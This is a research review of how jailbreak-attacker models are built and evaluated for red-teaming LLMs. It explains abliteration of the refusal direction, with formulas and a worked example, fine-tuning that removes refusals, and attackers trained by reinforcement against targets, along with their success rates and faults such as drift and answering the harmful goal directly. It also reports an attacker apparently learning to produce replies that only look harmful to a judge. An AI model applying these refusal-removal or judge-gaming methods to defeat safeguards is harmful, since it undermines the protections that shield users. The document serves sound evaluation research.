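A new attack method needs to beat the previous ones, and the fairest comparison keeps everything else the same, including the attacker. This gives each paper a good reason to reuse the previous paper's attacker. Mehrotra and colleagues, for example, took Vicuna from PAIR. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) still uses Mixtral, a 2023 model, against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and cites a 2025 paper as precedent.

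*AgenticRed* combines a newer model, GPT-5, which designs the attack software and improves it over several generations, with an older one, Mixtral, which writes the prompts. The best design achieved 96% of HarmBench's standard goals against Llama-2-7B, compared with 7.5% for PAIR in HarmBench's own tests. Part of that difference may come from the judge, because Yuan and colleagues used HarmBench's official scoring model to guide the attack, which Mazeika and colleagues explicitly forbid. For their third target, Qwen3-8B, Yuan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Qwen3-8B as the attacker to avoid a mismatch in capability. That is a sensible reason to change the default attacker, and it applies even more to stronger targets.

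Researchers reuse attacker instructions as well as models. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) repeats PAIR's instructions almost word for word, including the sample assessment of a failed attempt. Chao and colleagues wrote them for the models of 2023, and the instructions state bluntly that the prompt must cause unethical, illegal or dangerous behaviour. A recent safety-trained model may well refuse them, which would give researchers another reason to go back to an older attacker.

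Keeping the attacker fixed works well for comparing methods within one paper, but is much less useful for judging whether targets are becoming safer. Suppose a 2023 attacker achieves 50% of its goals against an older model and 20% against its successor. The successor may have better safety training, or it may just be better at recognising clumsy attacks, in which case a current attacker might achieve 60% against both. Testing with the old attacker alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and the problem gets worse each year the attacker stays the same.

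Results for the same method are also hard to compare between papers. PAIR's published ASR against Vicuna-13B is 59% in HarmBench, 94% in Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, and from 69% to 100% in Chao and colleagues' own experiments. These tests used different attackers (Vicuna, Mixtral or GPT-3.5), but also different lists of goals and different judges.

Mazeika and colleagues found that even the length of the target's reply could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge matches phrases. They let targets write up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the limit in the other two papers was 150.

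Some of this variation remains even when the attacker is the same. Mehrotra and colleagues reran PAIR with Vicuna as the attacker on the same 50 goals that Chao and colleagues used, and got 94% against Vicuna instead of 100%, and 0% against Llama-2-7B instead of 10%. These differences are about as large as the ten points that separated Mixtral from Vicuna in PAIR's comparison of attackers. Measuring how the attacker affects the score therefore requires an experiment that changes only the attacker, with the same goals, judge and number of attempts.

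## How does removing the refusal direction work, and how much refusal is left?

Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it can no longer produce the internal pattern behind its refusals. This often removes most refusals, but the share left varies widely. In one 2026 test, different edits of the same model left it refusing from under 1% to 90% of harmful requests.

### Finding the direction

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A direction is a fixed set of proportions in which the numbers change together.

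Arditi and colleagues gave harmful and harmless instructions to 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activations just after the end of each instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. They then averaged the activations over each set of instructions and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaling the difference to a length of one gives the refusal direction, *r*:

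*r* = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of that difference

Each layer gives a slightly different candidate for the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues chose the one that best suppressed refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them after the refusal direction was removed. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "potentially harmful".

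To remove the direction while the model is running, one subtracts from each activation *x* the part that lies along *r*:

*x*′ = *x* − *r rᵀx*

Here *rᵀx* is a single number that measures how far *x* points along *r*. The same result can be made permanent by editing each weight matrix *W* that adds to the activations:

*W*′ = *W* − *r rᵀW*

This works because the edited matrix's output has no component along *r*, whatever the input. Since *r* has length one, *rᵀr* = 1, so multiplying the edited matrix by *rᵀ* gives *rᵀW*′ = *rᵀW* − *rᵀW* = 0. The edit needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, which helps explain why abliterated models are so common.

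### A two-dimensional example

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the edit. Suppose the average activation is (7, 1) for harmless requests and (10, 5) for harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

The harmless average has a component of 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 along *r*, and the harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Subtracting 5*r* = (3, 4) from the harmless average and 10*r* = (6, 8) from the harmful average leaves (4, −3) in both cases. The two averages are identical, so later layers can't use a difference between them to trigger a refusal.

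Editing the weights does the same thing in advance. Suppose a matrix has the columns (7, 1) and (10, 5), and outputs one for a harmless request and the other for a harmful request. The formula turns both columns into (4, −3).

The edit makes only the averages identical. Individual requests also differ in directions other than *r*, and any refusal that depends on those differences will remain.

### What else the edit can remove

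The edit can also damage the model. In the example, the average harmless request had a component of 5 along *r*. The edit set that component to zero, which moved the average from (7, 1) to (4, −3), although the model was already answering those requests. If later layers used the component for ordinary tasks, it is no longer available to them.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes a variant that first removes the part of *r* that points along the harmless average. In the example, this variant leaves the harmless average unchanged at (7, 1) and moves the harmful one to (10.5, 1.5), so part of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remains.

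There is evidence that the simple version removes more than it needs to. Arditi and colleagues found that edited models did slightly worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a direction that would suppress refusals while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Removing it cost about 40% less accuracy on TruthfulQA, on average, than removing the difference between the averages. Some of what the simple edit removes is therefore unnecessary for suppressing refusals. (A later section covers the wider losses of capability.)

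Arditi and colleagues also warn that they don't know what their direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. This could matter for a jailbreak attacker, which has to predict what the target will refuse in order to disguise it.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, harmfulness at the instruction and refusal just after it. A model can still recognise a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the positions after the instruction, so removing it may leave most of the model's ability to recognise harm intact. This is an inference and would need testing on edited attacker models.

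### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction can suppress most refusals. Whether refusal really consists of one direction is disputed.

Wollschläger and colleagues make the main case that more than one direction controls refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of directions, which they call cones, where removing any one direction suppresses refusals. The cones had up to five dimensions, but removing a direction worked less reliably as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

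Two directions at right angles may still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay equally strong in the model when another is removed, and they found several. When they removed these together from a small Gemma model, each additional direction suppressed more refusals, though the gains were small after the fourth. This suggests that the directions are parts of different mechanisms. However, the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, and they say this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

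*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, including safety refusals and refusals of incomplete questions or tasks the model couldn't do. The refusal directions for these kinds differed considerably, but adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as by objecting on moral grounds or by saying it was only a machine.

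Removing the direction for a single category usually eliminated less than a quarter of refusals on a pooled set of prompts that the models had refused. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories eliminated 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while the models still refused 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing the same direction eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals, unless safety prompts made up little of the pool.

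*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original view. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a single direction was enough to control safety refusals, and adding more helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well. But when a model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control its refusals. The experiment used only two small models and 50 prompts per condition.

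Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of directions that take part in refusal with the number an edit has to remove. Cutting any one internal signal is enough if a refusal needs several at once, but the edit has to cut them all if each can trigger a refusal by itself. Removing any one direction in the cones works, which fits the idea that several signals are needed together. The gains from removing several independent directions suggest that some signals, possibly in the same model, can also act alone.

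In the models tested so far, removing one well-chosen direction seems to prevent most safety refusals. An edit aimed at those refusals may not prevent other failures, such as the attacker responding with a clarifying question or a statement that it can't contact another model. These failures leave the target untested, just as a refusal on moral grounds would.

### How much refusal Young found after the edit

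*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Young took an older and a newer model from each of four families, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models, and applied four or five edits to each model. Most of the edits removed one or more refusal directions, but one adjusted the weights by optimisation without estimating a direction. All the edits had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how much they could change the model's output on harmless prompts.

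Young then gave every model 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to choose the edits. They came from HarmBench, three other public sets and a collection of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled. WildGuard, an automatic judge, classified each reply as a refusal or not. An edited model's residual refusal is the share of prompts it still refuses.

| Model | Refused before editing | Refused after editing, lowest to highest |
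|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (older) | 76.8% | 3.9% to 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 89.9% | 14.0% to 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B (older) | 88.3% | 26.6% to 73.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 89.3% | 0.6% to 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B (older) | 83.2% | 3.6% to 33.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (newer) | 84.1% | 10.8% to 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 (older) | 55.7% | 3.7% to 32.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (newer) | 73.6% | 4.0% to 28.5% |
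| Qwen2.5-7B (older, small) | 72.1% | 4.7% to 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (newer, small) | 88.5% | 18.0% to 73.8% |

The 90.1% for Gemma-4-31B comes from a failed edit that left the model refusing as often as before. The other edits of that model ranged from 0.6% to 67.8%, so the label "abliterated" alone is a poor guide to how often a model refuses.

Newer models were harder to edit in some families but not in others. On average, the direction-based edits left 37 points more refusal on the newer OLMo model than on the older one, but one point less on the newer Mistral model. The optimised edit left 34 points more refusal on the newer Qwen model and 26 points less on the newer Gemma model than on their predecessors. Some newer models also refused more than the older ones before editing, by 13 points in the larger Qwen pair and 18 in the Mistral pair.

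Architecture may explain part of the variation. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of the edited matrices before adding it to the activations. They can rescale each number differently, which can restore part of the removed direction. In the two-dimensional example, the edited output (4, −3) has no component along *r*. If the model then doubles the second number, the output becomes (4, −6), which has a component along *r* of 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.4. When Young corrected one of the edits for this rescaling, refusal fell by 3 to 20 points on the four larger models affected, but the gap between the two OLMo models remained.

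Later layers may also compensate for what an edit removes, and developers can train models to resist the edit. Young cites a defence that adds decoy directions to misdirect the edit. This defence reduced one attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. If developers adopt such defences widely, researchers will find it harder to turn new models into attackers that don't refuse.

The remaining refusals can also cluster by subject. After the direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused malicious-code requests 49 points more often than the older one, but refused the public prompts 7 points less often. If an edited attacker had that pattern, most of the goals it left untested would be about cybersecurity.

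### How far to trust these figures

The amount of refusal left after an edit can vary a lot between runs. When Young repeated all ten edits of the two small Qwen models with a different random seed, residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. With the optimised edit, the newer model refused 14 points more than the older one in the first run, but they refused equally often in the second.

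Young made each edit of the larger models only once. If their results vary as much as those of the small models, a difference between two edited models must exceed about 26 points to stand out clearly from chance. Only five of the 16 comparisons between older and newer large models show a difference that large. Of the main results, only the increase for OLMo under the direction-based edits held up under both of Young's methods for estimating this variation.

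Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Abliteration tools commonly search the start of each reply for phrases such as "I can't". Young warned in the 2025 comparison that this counts some helpful answers as refusals and misses refusals that are worded differently. In the 2026 tests, keyword counts and WildGuard gave almost the same average refusal rate across 42 edited models, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On individual models, the two methods differed by an average of 7 points.

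Over whole replies, the keyword count was 8.4 points higher than the judge's, partly because long answers often include disclaimers. Agreement between the two methods fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.39 for the edited ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. No person checked the replies, so it isn't clear which method was more accurate.

A published refusal count can therefore mislead. The model card of one public edit of Qwen3.8-27B reports no refusals in 100 prompts. Young made the same type of edit twice with the same default settings, and the keyword counts were 59 and 63. Abliteration can also leave less refusal than the table shows. Young tested eight abliterated models released by other people, and four of them refused less than any of Young's own edits of the same model. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, while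 another refused 26.4%.

### Answering a harmful question is not the same as attacking

A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless. When the larger edited models gave replies that WildGuard did not count as refusals, a second classifier judged 75% of those replies harmful. If that average held for the edited version of Qwen3.8-27B that still refused 14% of requests, about 65% of all its replies would be harmful, even though 86% were not refusals. Some of the other non-refusals may have been evasive or off-topic, and Young's limit on length cut many replies short.

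All of Young's prompts also ask directly for something harmful, whereas a jailbreak attacker has to persuade another model to comply. Whether a model answers harmful requests and whether it agrees to jailbreak another model are poor predictors of each other.

Before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B refused 72% and 77% of Young's prompts. But in the self-play experiments described earlier, unedited Qwen-2.5 models almost never refused to write an attack. Some of the self-play requests were harmless, which probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. Abliteration might therefore be unnecessary to get such a model to write attacks.

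Conversely, an edited model might answer nearly every harmful question and still refuse some requests to manipulate another AI. Researchers usually calculate the refusal direction from short harmful questions, and the results of Joad and colleagues suggest that a direction from one type of request may not transfer well to another. None of the refusal-direction studies discussed here tested an edited model as an attacker, so there is no direct measure of how often this kind of refusal occurs.

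Standing instructions can also bring refusals back. Arditi and colleagues found that the edited Llama-2-70B produced harmful replies to 62.9% of HarmBench requests without its developer's default instructions, but only 4.4% with them. The edited Qwen-72B barely changed, going from 79.2% without its default instructions to 78.0% with them. Llama-2's instructions contain explicit safety rules, but further tests suggested that their content did not fully explain the difference. Attackers always work under long instructions, which may also affect how often they refuse, but Young used only a one-line instruction to be helpful. Young also switched off step-by-step reasoning, which many recent attackers use and which can lead to refusals.

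Removing refusals doesn't teach a model to attack. A willing model may still reveal its purpose to the target, as Qwen2.5-14B did in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, or write messages that contain no attack, as Llama-3.3-70B did in tests by Rahman and colleagues. Young describes a defence that lets an edit remove the refusals but makes most answers to hazardous requests false. Someone who measured only the refusal rate would count all of these cases as successes.

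If an edited attacker refused as often as the models in Young's tests, the choice of edit could change the robustness score substantially. In the earlier example, where conversations last ten turns and each real attack turn has a 10% chance of success, an attacker that never refuses succeeds in 65% of conversations. That falls to 59% if the attacker refuses 14% of turns at random, like the most compliant of Young's edits of Qwen3.8-27B, and to 23% if it refuses 74%, like the least compliant.

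The best check is to give the edited model the actual attack instructions, run it on a sample of goals from every category, and read what it writes. This measures how often it completes the attack task. Running the unedited model on the same sample would show whether the edit was needed.

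## How does fine-tuning remove refusals, and what faults does it add to an attacker?

Fine-tuning removes refusals by training a model further on examples of complying with requests. A small amount of training is often enough, because the original safety training changed how the model responds to harmful requests but left most of its knowledge in place. The new attacker rarely refuses, but it may answer the harmful question itself instead of trying to get the target model to answer it. It may also lose track of its goal in a long conversation, and very small models may stop making sense.

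### Why a little training is enough

Panfilov and colleagues call safety training "shallow", meaning that a short round of further training easily undoes it. They cite Qi and colleagues, who argue that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a reply. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so the opening, such as an apology or the start of an answer, usually determines whether the rest of the reply refuses or answers. To remove refusals, further training therefore has to change little more than the opening.

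Suppose a model opens 99% of its responses with a refusal and the other 1% with an answer. If training raises the odds of an answer by a factor of 1,000, the refusal rate falls to 9%. The model computes a score for each possible token, and probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so the gap between two scores has to move by only about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Every training example pushes the gap in the same direction, whatever its subject.

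Refusals can also weaken by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can compromise a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) attributes this to drift and distortion in the internal patterns that refusals depend on, and to updates for the new task interfering with those that support refusing.

### How this differs from abliteration

Abliteration changes a weight matrix only along the refusal direction *r*. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way reduces error on the training examples, and that change is not confined to *r*.

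*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that when fine-tuning on a few examples damages a model's refusals, the change to the weights along *r* is only 2.1 to 2.5 times as large as along a random direction. If each activation contains 4,096 numbers, a common size, a random direction accounts on average for about 0.02% of the squared size of the change. A few times that is still well under 1%, whereas for abliteration the figure is 100%. Yet removing *r* from the same models before any fine-tuning cut their refusal rate from at least 92% to at most 6%. Fine-tuning and abliteration can therefore cause much the same loss of refusals through very different changes to the weights.

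A fine-tuned model may still contain a working refusal mechanism. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) examined a Llama-2-7B model that had become easier to jailbreak after training on medical data. Writing the original model's refusal direction back into one layer lowered an automated attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. However, there was less to repair because the medical model had never stopped refusing plain harmful requests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, where the training did target refusals, the best steering attempt raised a Llama model's refusal rate to only 37%, compared with 92% originally.

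The order of the steps matters when combining the methods. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used a direct edit to remove refusals from models, then gave them ordinary instruction training. The refusals largely came back, although only about 0.1% of the training answers were refusals and the training did not reverse the edit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, left the edit's effect in place. Someone who abliterates a model and then fine-tunes it for another purpose should measure its refusals again afterward.

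Unlike abliteration, which shows the model no new examples, fine-tuning also teaches the model any habit that its training examples share. One of those habits is a serious problem for a jailbreak attacker.

### Attackers that answer the question themselves

Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open-weight models so that refusals would not distort their comparison of attackers. When instructed to write a prompt that would get a harmful answer out of the target, many of the fine-tuned models wrote the harmful answer themselves.

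Fine-tuning that removes refusals trains a model to answer harmful requests directly, so the model finds the harmful goal in its attack instructions and answers it. Panfilov and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the harmful content. They built on an earlier method by Volkov, who had not reported the fault, perhaps because it appears only when a model is given a harmful request and has to do something other than answer it. Abliteration does not train the model on answers to harmful requests, so it may cause the fault less often, but none of the studies discussed here tested this.

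The fault invalidates a robustness measurement because the target receives a finished harmful text instead of a request it could refuse. The target may object to the text, comment on it or ignore it. Under HarmBench's judging rules, a reply that only discusses or reacts to harmful material from elsewhere doesn't count as a jailbreak. If the judge applies this rule correctly, the software records a failed attack and the target looks robust. A judge with a looser standard for jailbreaks could make the opposite mistake and record a success when the target only repeated what the attacker wrote.

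A fine-tuned attacker can answer a harmful request itself instead of writing a message that asks the target to answer it. Counting refusals doesn't detect this fault, because the model never refuses. The usual test of whether fine-tuning has worked also misses it. Panfilov and colleagues sent their models harmful requests directly and counted how many they carried out, and a model that answers every harmful question gets a perfect score on that test. The fault is also harder to notice by reading the messages than the empty attacks Rahman and colleagues describe, which look bland, because a direct answer looks like the work of an uninhibited attacker. To catch it, a tester has to check whether each message asks the target for something.

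An attacker that answers the question itself on half of its turns can have a refusal rate of zero, but it loses as many chances as one that refuses on half of its turns.

Panfilov and colleagues addressed the fault by training the models further on ordinary, harmless instructions. This presumably restored the models' tendency to follow the whole of an instruction, not just its most striking part. They say the fault occurred often but give no rate before or after this training, so it isn't clear how much of it remained. They also tested the finished models on standard benchmarks, and scores for general knowledge barely changed (the next section covers the losses elsewhere).

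### Small models that stop making sense

Larger models were easier to fine-tune in this way than smaller ones. Models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters were especially difficult and often produced incoherent or repetitive text afterwards. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the difference has to do with how models of different sizes store what they learn.

Adjusting the training by hand when a model went wrong was sensible, but it meant the attackers were not all trained the same way. A small attacker's low score could reflect either its limited ability or damage from the fine-tuning.

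The scoring makes this harder to work out. The attack software expects each prompt in a fixed format, and Panfilov and colleagues count a malformed attempt as a failed jailbreak because they attribute the error to the attacker's lack of capability. That is fair if the original model would have made the same error. If fine-tuning caused it, the rule wrongly treats the damage as a lack of capability. In the earlier ASR@25 example, ten malformed attempts out of 25 would lower the score from 72% to 54%, even though the attacker's well-formed attacks are as good as before.

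### Attackers that drift from their goal

The attacker in ADVERSA had a different fault, which appeared only in long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on standalone adversarial prompts, then used it in conversations of up to 30 turns. After about 15 turns, it began to abandon its goal and copy the target's helpful tone. Between turns 20 and 30, it wrote messages that contained no attack, such as "Thank you for your thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift.

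The proposed explanation is a mismatch between training and use. The model was trained only on adversarial text, but in a long conversation, more and more of its context comes from the target, which is polite and articulate even when it refuses. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the attacker becomes more cooperative as the target's replies accumulate.

This explanation is plausible, but Owiredu-Ashley did not test it against a model with different training. The description of the training data also mentions a program for generating multi-turn attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the model saw only single prompts. Feng and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, which did not have this training, also drifted toward harmless requests in later turns when used as an attacker. They report that the target's safe replies distracted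 it, so that it often sent almost the same prompt again. Their finding supports the idea that the target's text causes the attacker to drift, but it suggests that single-prompt training is at most part of the cause. The thanks and compliments may simply be chat-assistant habits, since both models were chat assistants before they were used as attackers.

Drift makes a target seem to have withstood more attack turns than it did. Suppose each real attack turn has a 3% chance of success. An attacker that keeps attacking for 30 turns succeeds in 60% of conversations, while one that drifts after turn 15 succeeds in 37%. The log shows 30 turns and no attacker refusals in both cases.

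Before the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut conversations from 30 turns to ten and added an instruction telling the attacker that its turns were limited and that it must never compliment the target or copy its tone. The reported results show no drift of the earlier kind, but the shorter limit alone could explain that, since the problem had only emerged at around turn 15. Running 30 turns with the new instruction would show whether the instruction helps.

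The changes did not prevent the three refusals against Gemini described earlier, and Owiredu-Ashley considers the training mismatch a plausible factor in those too. Milder drift may also have remained. In conversations without a jailbreak, the targets' harm scores tended to settle at the bottom of the scale between turns 6 and 10. Owiredu-Ashley reads this as a sign that the targets were refusing more firmly, but weaker attacks in the later turns could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require reading the attacker's messages.

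Owiredu-Ashley argues that the proper fix is to train on long conversations in which the attacker sticks to its goal, and that no public benchmark provides them. Two other projects have trained attackers on whole conversations, though much shorter ones.

### Models trained to attack

SEMA-Auto and MTSA both go beyond removing refusals and train the attacker on the results of its own attacks.

Feng and colleagues built SEMA-Auto mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tried a larger Qwen model and a small Llama. These are ordinary chat models, and the method has no separate step for removing refusals. That fits the earlier evidence that Qwen-2.5 models almost never refuse to write attacks.

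The untrained Qwen model was a poor attacker even though it cooperated. SEMA-Auto lets the attacker decide when to stop, and the model often misjudged this. It gave up after 35% of the target's outright refusals and kept attacking after 57% of replies that had already complied but included a disclaimer. When a reply came close to success, the next one was worse 66% of the time and better 23% of the time. Changing the order in which the instructions listed continuing and stopping raised the share of turns on which the model stopped from 3.9% to 44%.

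Training has two stages. In the first, the model writes complete attack plans, the software runs them against a target, and the model learns from the labelled conversations when to continue and when to stop. In the second, it attacks the target live and receives a reward based on whether the final reply satisfies the original goal. This discourages drift, because a friendly conversation about something harmless receives little reward.

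The second stage accounted for most of the gain in attack success. The table shows the share of HarmBench goals each attacker achieved in a single attempt, averaged over four targets.

| Starting model | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.8% | 87.7% |

The comparison does not include abliterated or uncensored versions of the same models, so it can't show exactly how much better a trained attacker is than a model that has only had its refusals removed. But all three models were already producing attacks after the first stage, and the gains of 43 to 72 points are too large to come from a few remaining refusals.

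Training a model to attack also adds faults. In early versions of SEMA-Auto, the attacker quickly learned either to always stop after one turn or to never stop, and it did not recover. Feng and colleagues fixed this by teaching the stopping decision separately from the attack. They also had to limit the length of each message, because the attacker sometimes wrote increasingly long, meaningless prompts that used up the space for the whole conversation.

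Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, started from Zephyr-7B-beta, the most compliant model in the earlier HarmBench comparison. They first used examples of several styles of attack to teach it to write an assessment of the conversation before each message. Removing these assessments from the training data made the attacker noticeably weaker. They then trained the attacker against a target for three rounds, teaching it to prefer its more successful messages and giving it an extra reward for variety. At the same time, they trained the target to resist it.

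How readily the starting model answers harmful questions seems to matter little once it has been trained as an attacker. Guo and colleagues repeated the first round with Qwen2.5-7B, which refuses far more direct harmful requests than Zephyr does. The two attackers drew almost equally harmful replies at every turn, although Qwen's attacks were more varied.

Training on whole conversations did not stop the attacker from weakening in long ones. The MTSA attacker trained on conversations of at most five turns. In a longer test, the average harm score rose from 2.56 at turn 1 to 3.49 at turn 3, then fell to 2.84 at turn 5 and 2.15 at turn 8, below where it started. Guo and colleagues explain that their strategy depends on effective attacks in the first few turns and that the model can't plan much further ahead. Like an attacker that thanks the target, this one puts less pressure on the target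 in later turns than a tester would expect from the turn count.

### How well trained attackers transfer

An attacker trained against one target may learn that target's particular weaknesses and do badly against others. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers trained on one target often failed against newer ones.

MTSA's results are mixed on this point. Its attacker trained against Zephyr and Llama-2-7B. Between the first and third rounds, its ASR on 200 AdvBench goals rose by 7.5 points against Zephyr and 4 against Llama-2, and by 13 against Vicuna-7B and 7.5 against GPT-3.5, neither of which was used in training. Against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the strongest targets, it rose by only 1.5 points, or three goals out of 200, which could easily be chance. The attacker still reached 66.5% against GPT-4o and 56% against Claude 3.5, so much of what it learned in the first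 round carried over, but the later rounds added little.

Feng and colleagues gave SEMA-Auto a harder test. They trained it against Llama-3.1-8B alone and then tried it on other targets, including some recent models with much stronger safety training. They also trained a separate attacker against each of the hardest targets. The figures are for a single attempt at each of 159 HarmBench goals, and a dash means no reported result.

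| Target | Trained only against Llama-3.1-8B | Trained against this target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.6% | – |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | – |
| GPT-oss-120B | 10.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | – | 38.4% |

The first attacker transferred very well to older and less protected models and badly to the hardened ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have seemed almost impossible to jailbreak in a test that used only this attacker. The second attacker used the same starting model and method, and it succeeded against Haiku 4.5 on two goals in three. The target was the same, so the whole difference came from the attacker's training.

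The attacker without specific training did worse on the hardened targets than GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that had never been trained to attack. Using Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that escalates gradually, GPT-4o succeeded on 47.2% of goals against GPT-oss-120B, 9.4% against GPT-5.4 and 14.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

The high scores in the last column come from HarmBench's own classifier and depend heavily on that choice of judge. Under a stricter judge built on GPT-4o-mini, the scores were only 28.9% for GPT-oss-120B, 34.0% for GPT-5.4, 28.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18.9% for GPT-6-Astra. In one conversation that Feng and colleagues publish, GPT-6-Astra described its answer about illegal firearms as a "non-operational overview", yet all three of their judges counted the final reply as a jailbreak. The attacker may therefore have partly learned to obtain replies that look harmful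 to a judge. Training against each target still raised the scores substantially under both judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the score under the stricter judge rose from 2.5% to 28.3%.

Training against the target doesn't guarantee a strong attacker either. Feng and colleagues trained both SEMA-Auto and a rival method, TRACE, against GPT-6-Astra. SEMA-Auto succeeded on 38.4% of goals and TRACE on 3.8%.

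## How much capability and instruction-following does a model lose with its refusals?

A model that loses its refusals usually keeps its knowledge but may get noticeably worse at following instructions. In published tests, fine-tuning has harmed instruction-following the most. Abliteration tends to reduce performance only slightly on average, although some edits badly damage a particular skill. Even after such losses, a strong model can outscore the older models that researchers would otherwise use as attackers.

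### What fine-tuned models keep and lose

Panfilov and colleagues tested their 22 fine-tuned attackers on three benchmarks and compared the scores with those of the original models. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and GSM8K contains school-level maths problems. IFEval prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as to meet a minimum length or use a keyword a certain number of times. The IFEval score is the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction.

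MMLU-Pro changed by at most 4 points in any model and fell by 0.4 points on average. IFEval fell in 20 of the 22 models, and by about 7 points on average across all 22. The table shows some of the models most relevant to choosing an attacker. Its "before" scores were calculated by reversing the reported changes, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after |
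|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75% | 57% | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 54% | 56% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67% | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 66% | 51% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 67% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 70% | 59% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 38% | 40% | 39% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51% | 48% | 42% | 40% |
| Vicuna-13B | 28% | 24% | 27% | 25% |

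IFEval has 541 prompts, so a difference of less than about 6 points between two scores near 50% could plausibly be due to chance. The small losses in Mixtral and Vicuna fall within that range. The larger Qwen2.5 models and Mistral-Small lost 14 to 18 points, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

Average MMLU-Pro scores were steady, but scores in some subjects changed. Psychology scores fell in 18 of the 22 models, by 2.5 points on average, while chemistry and engineering scores rose by about 2. Qwen2.5-32B gained 18 points in chemistry, though this kind of fine-tuning is very unlikely to have taught it any. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and the fine-tuned version may have been more likely to give an immediate answer. The psychology losses are small, but they may matter more to an attacker, because social-science scores correlated more closely with attack success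 than science and engineering scores did.

Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score rose from 17% to 67% after fine-tuning under a rule that accepts answers only in an exact form. The original and fine-tuned versions scored about the same under a looser rule, so the apparent improvement was mostly due to answer format. Most other models changed by 5 points or less, and the largest loss was 12 points, in the smallest Qwen model.

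### Did losing the refusals cause the damage?

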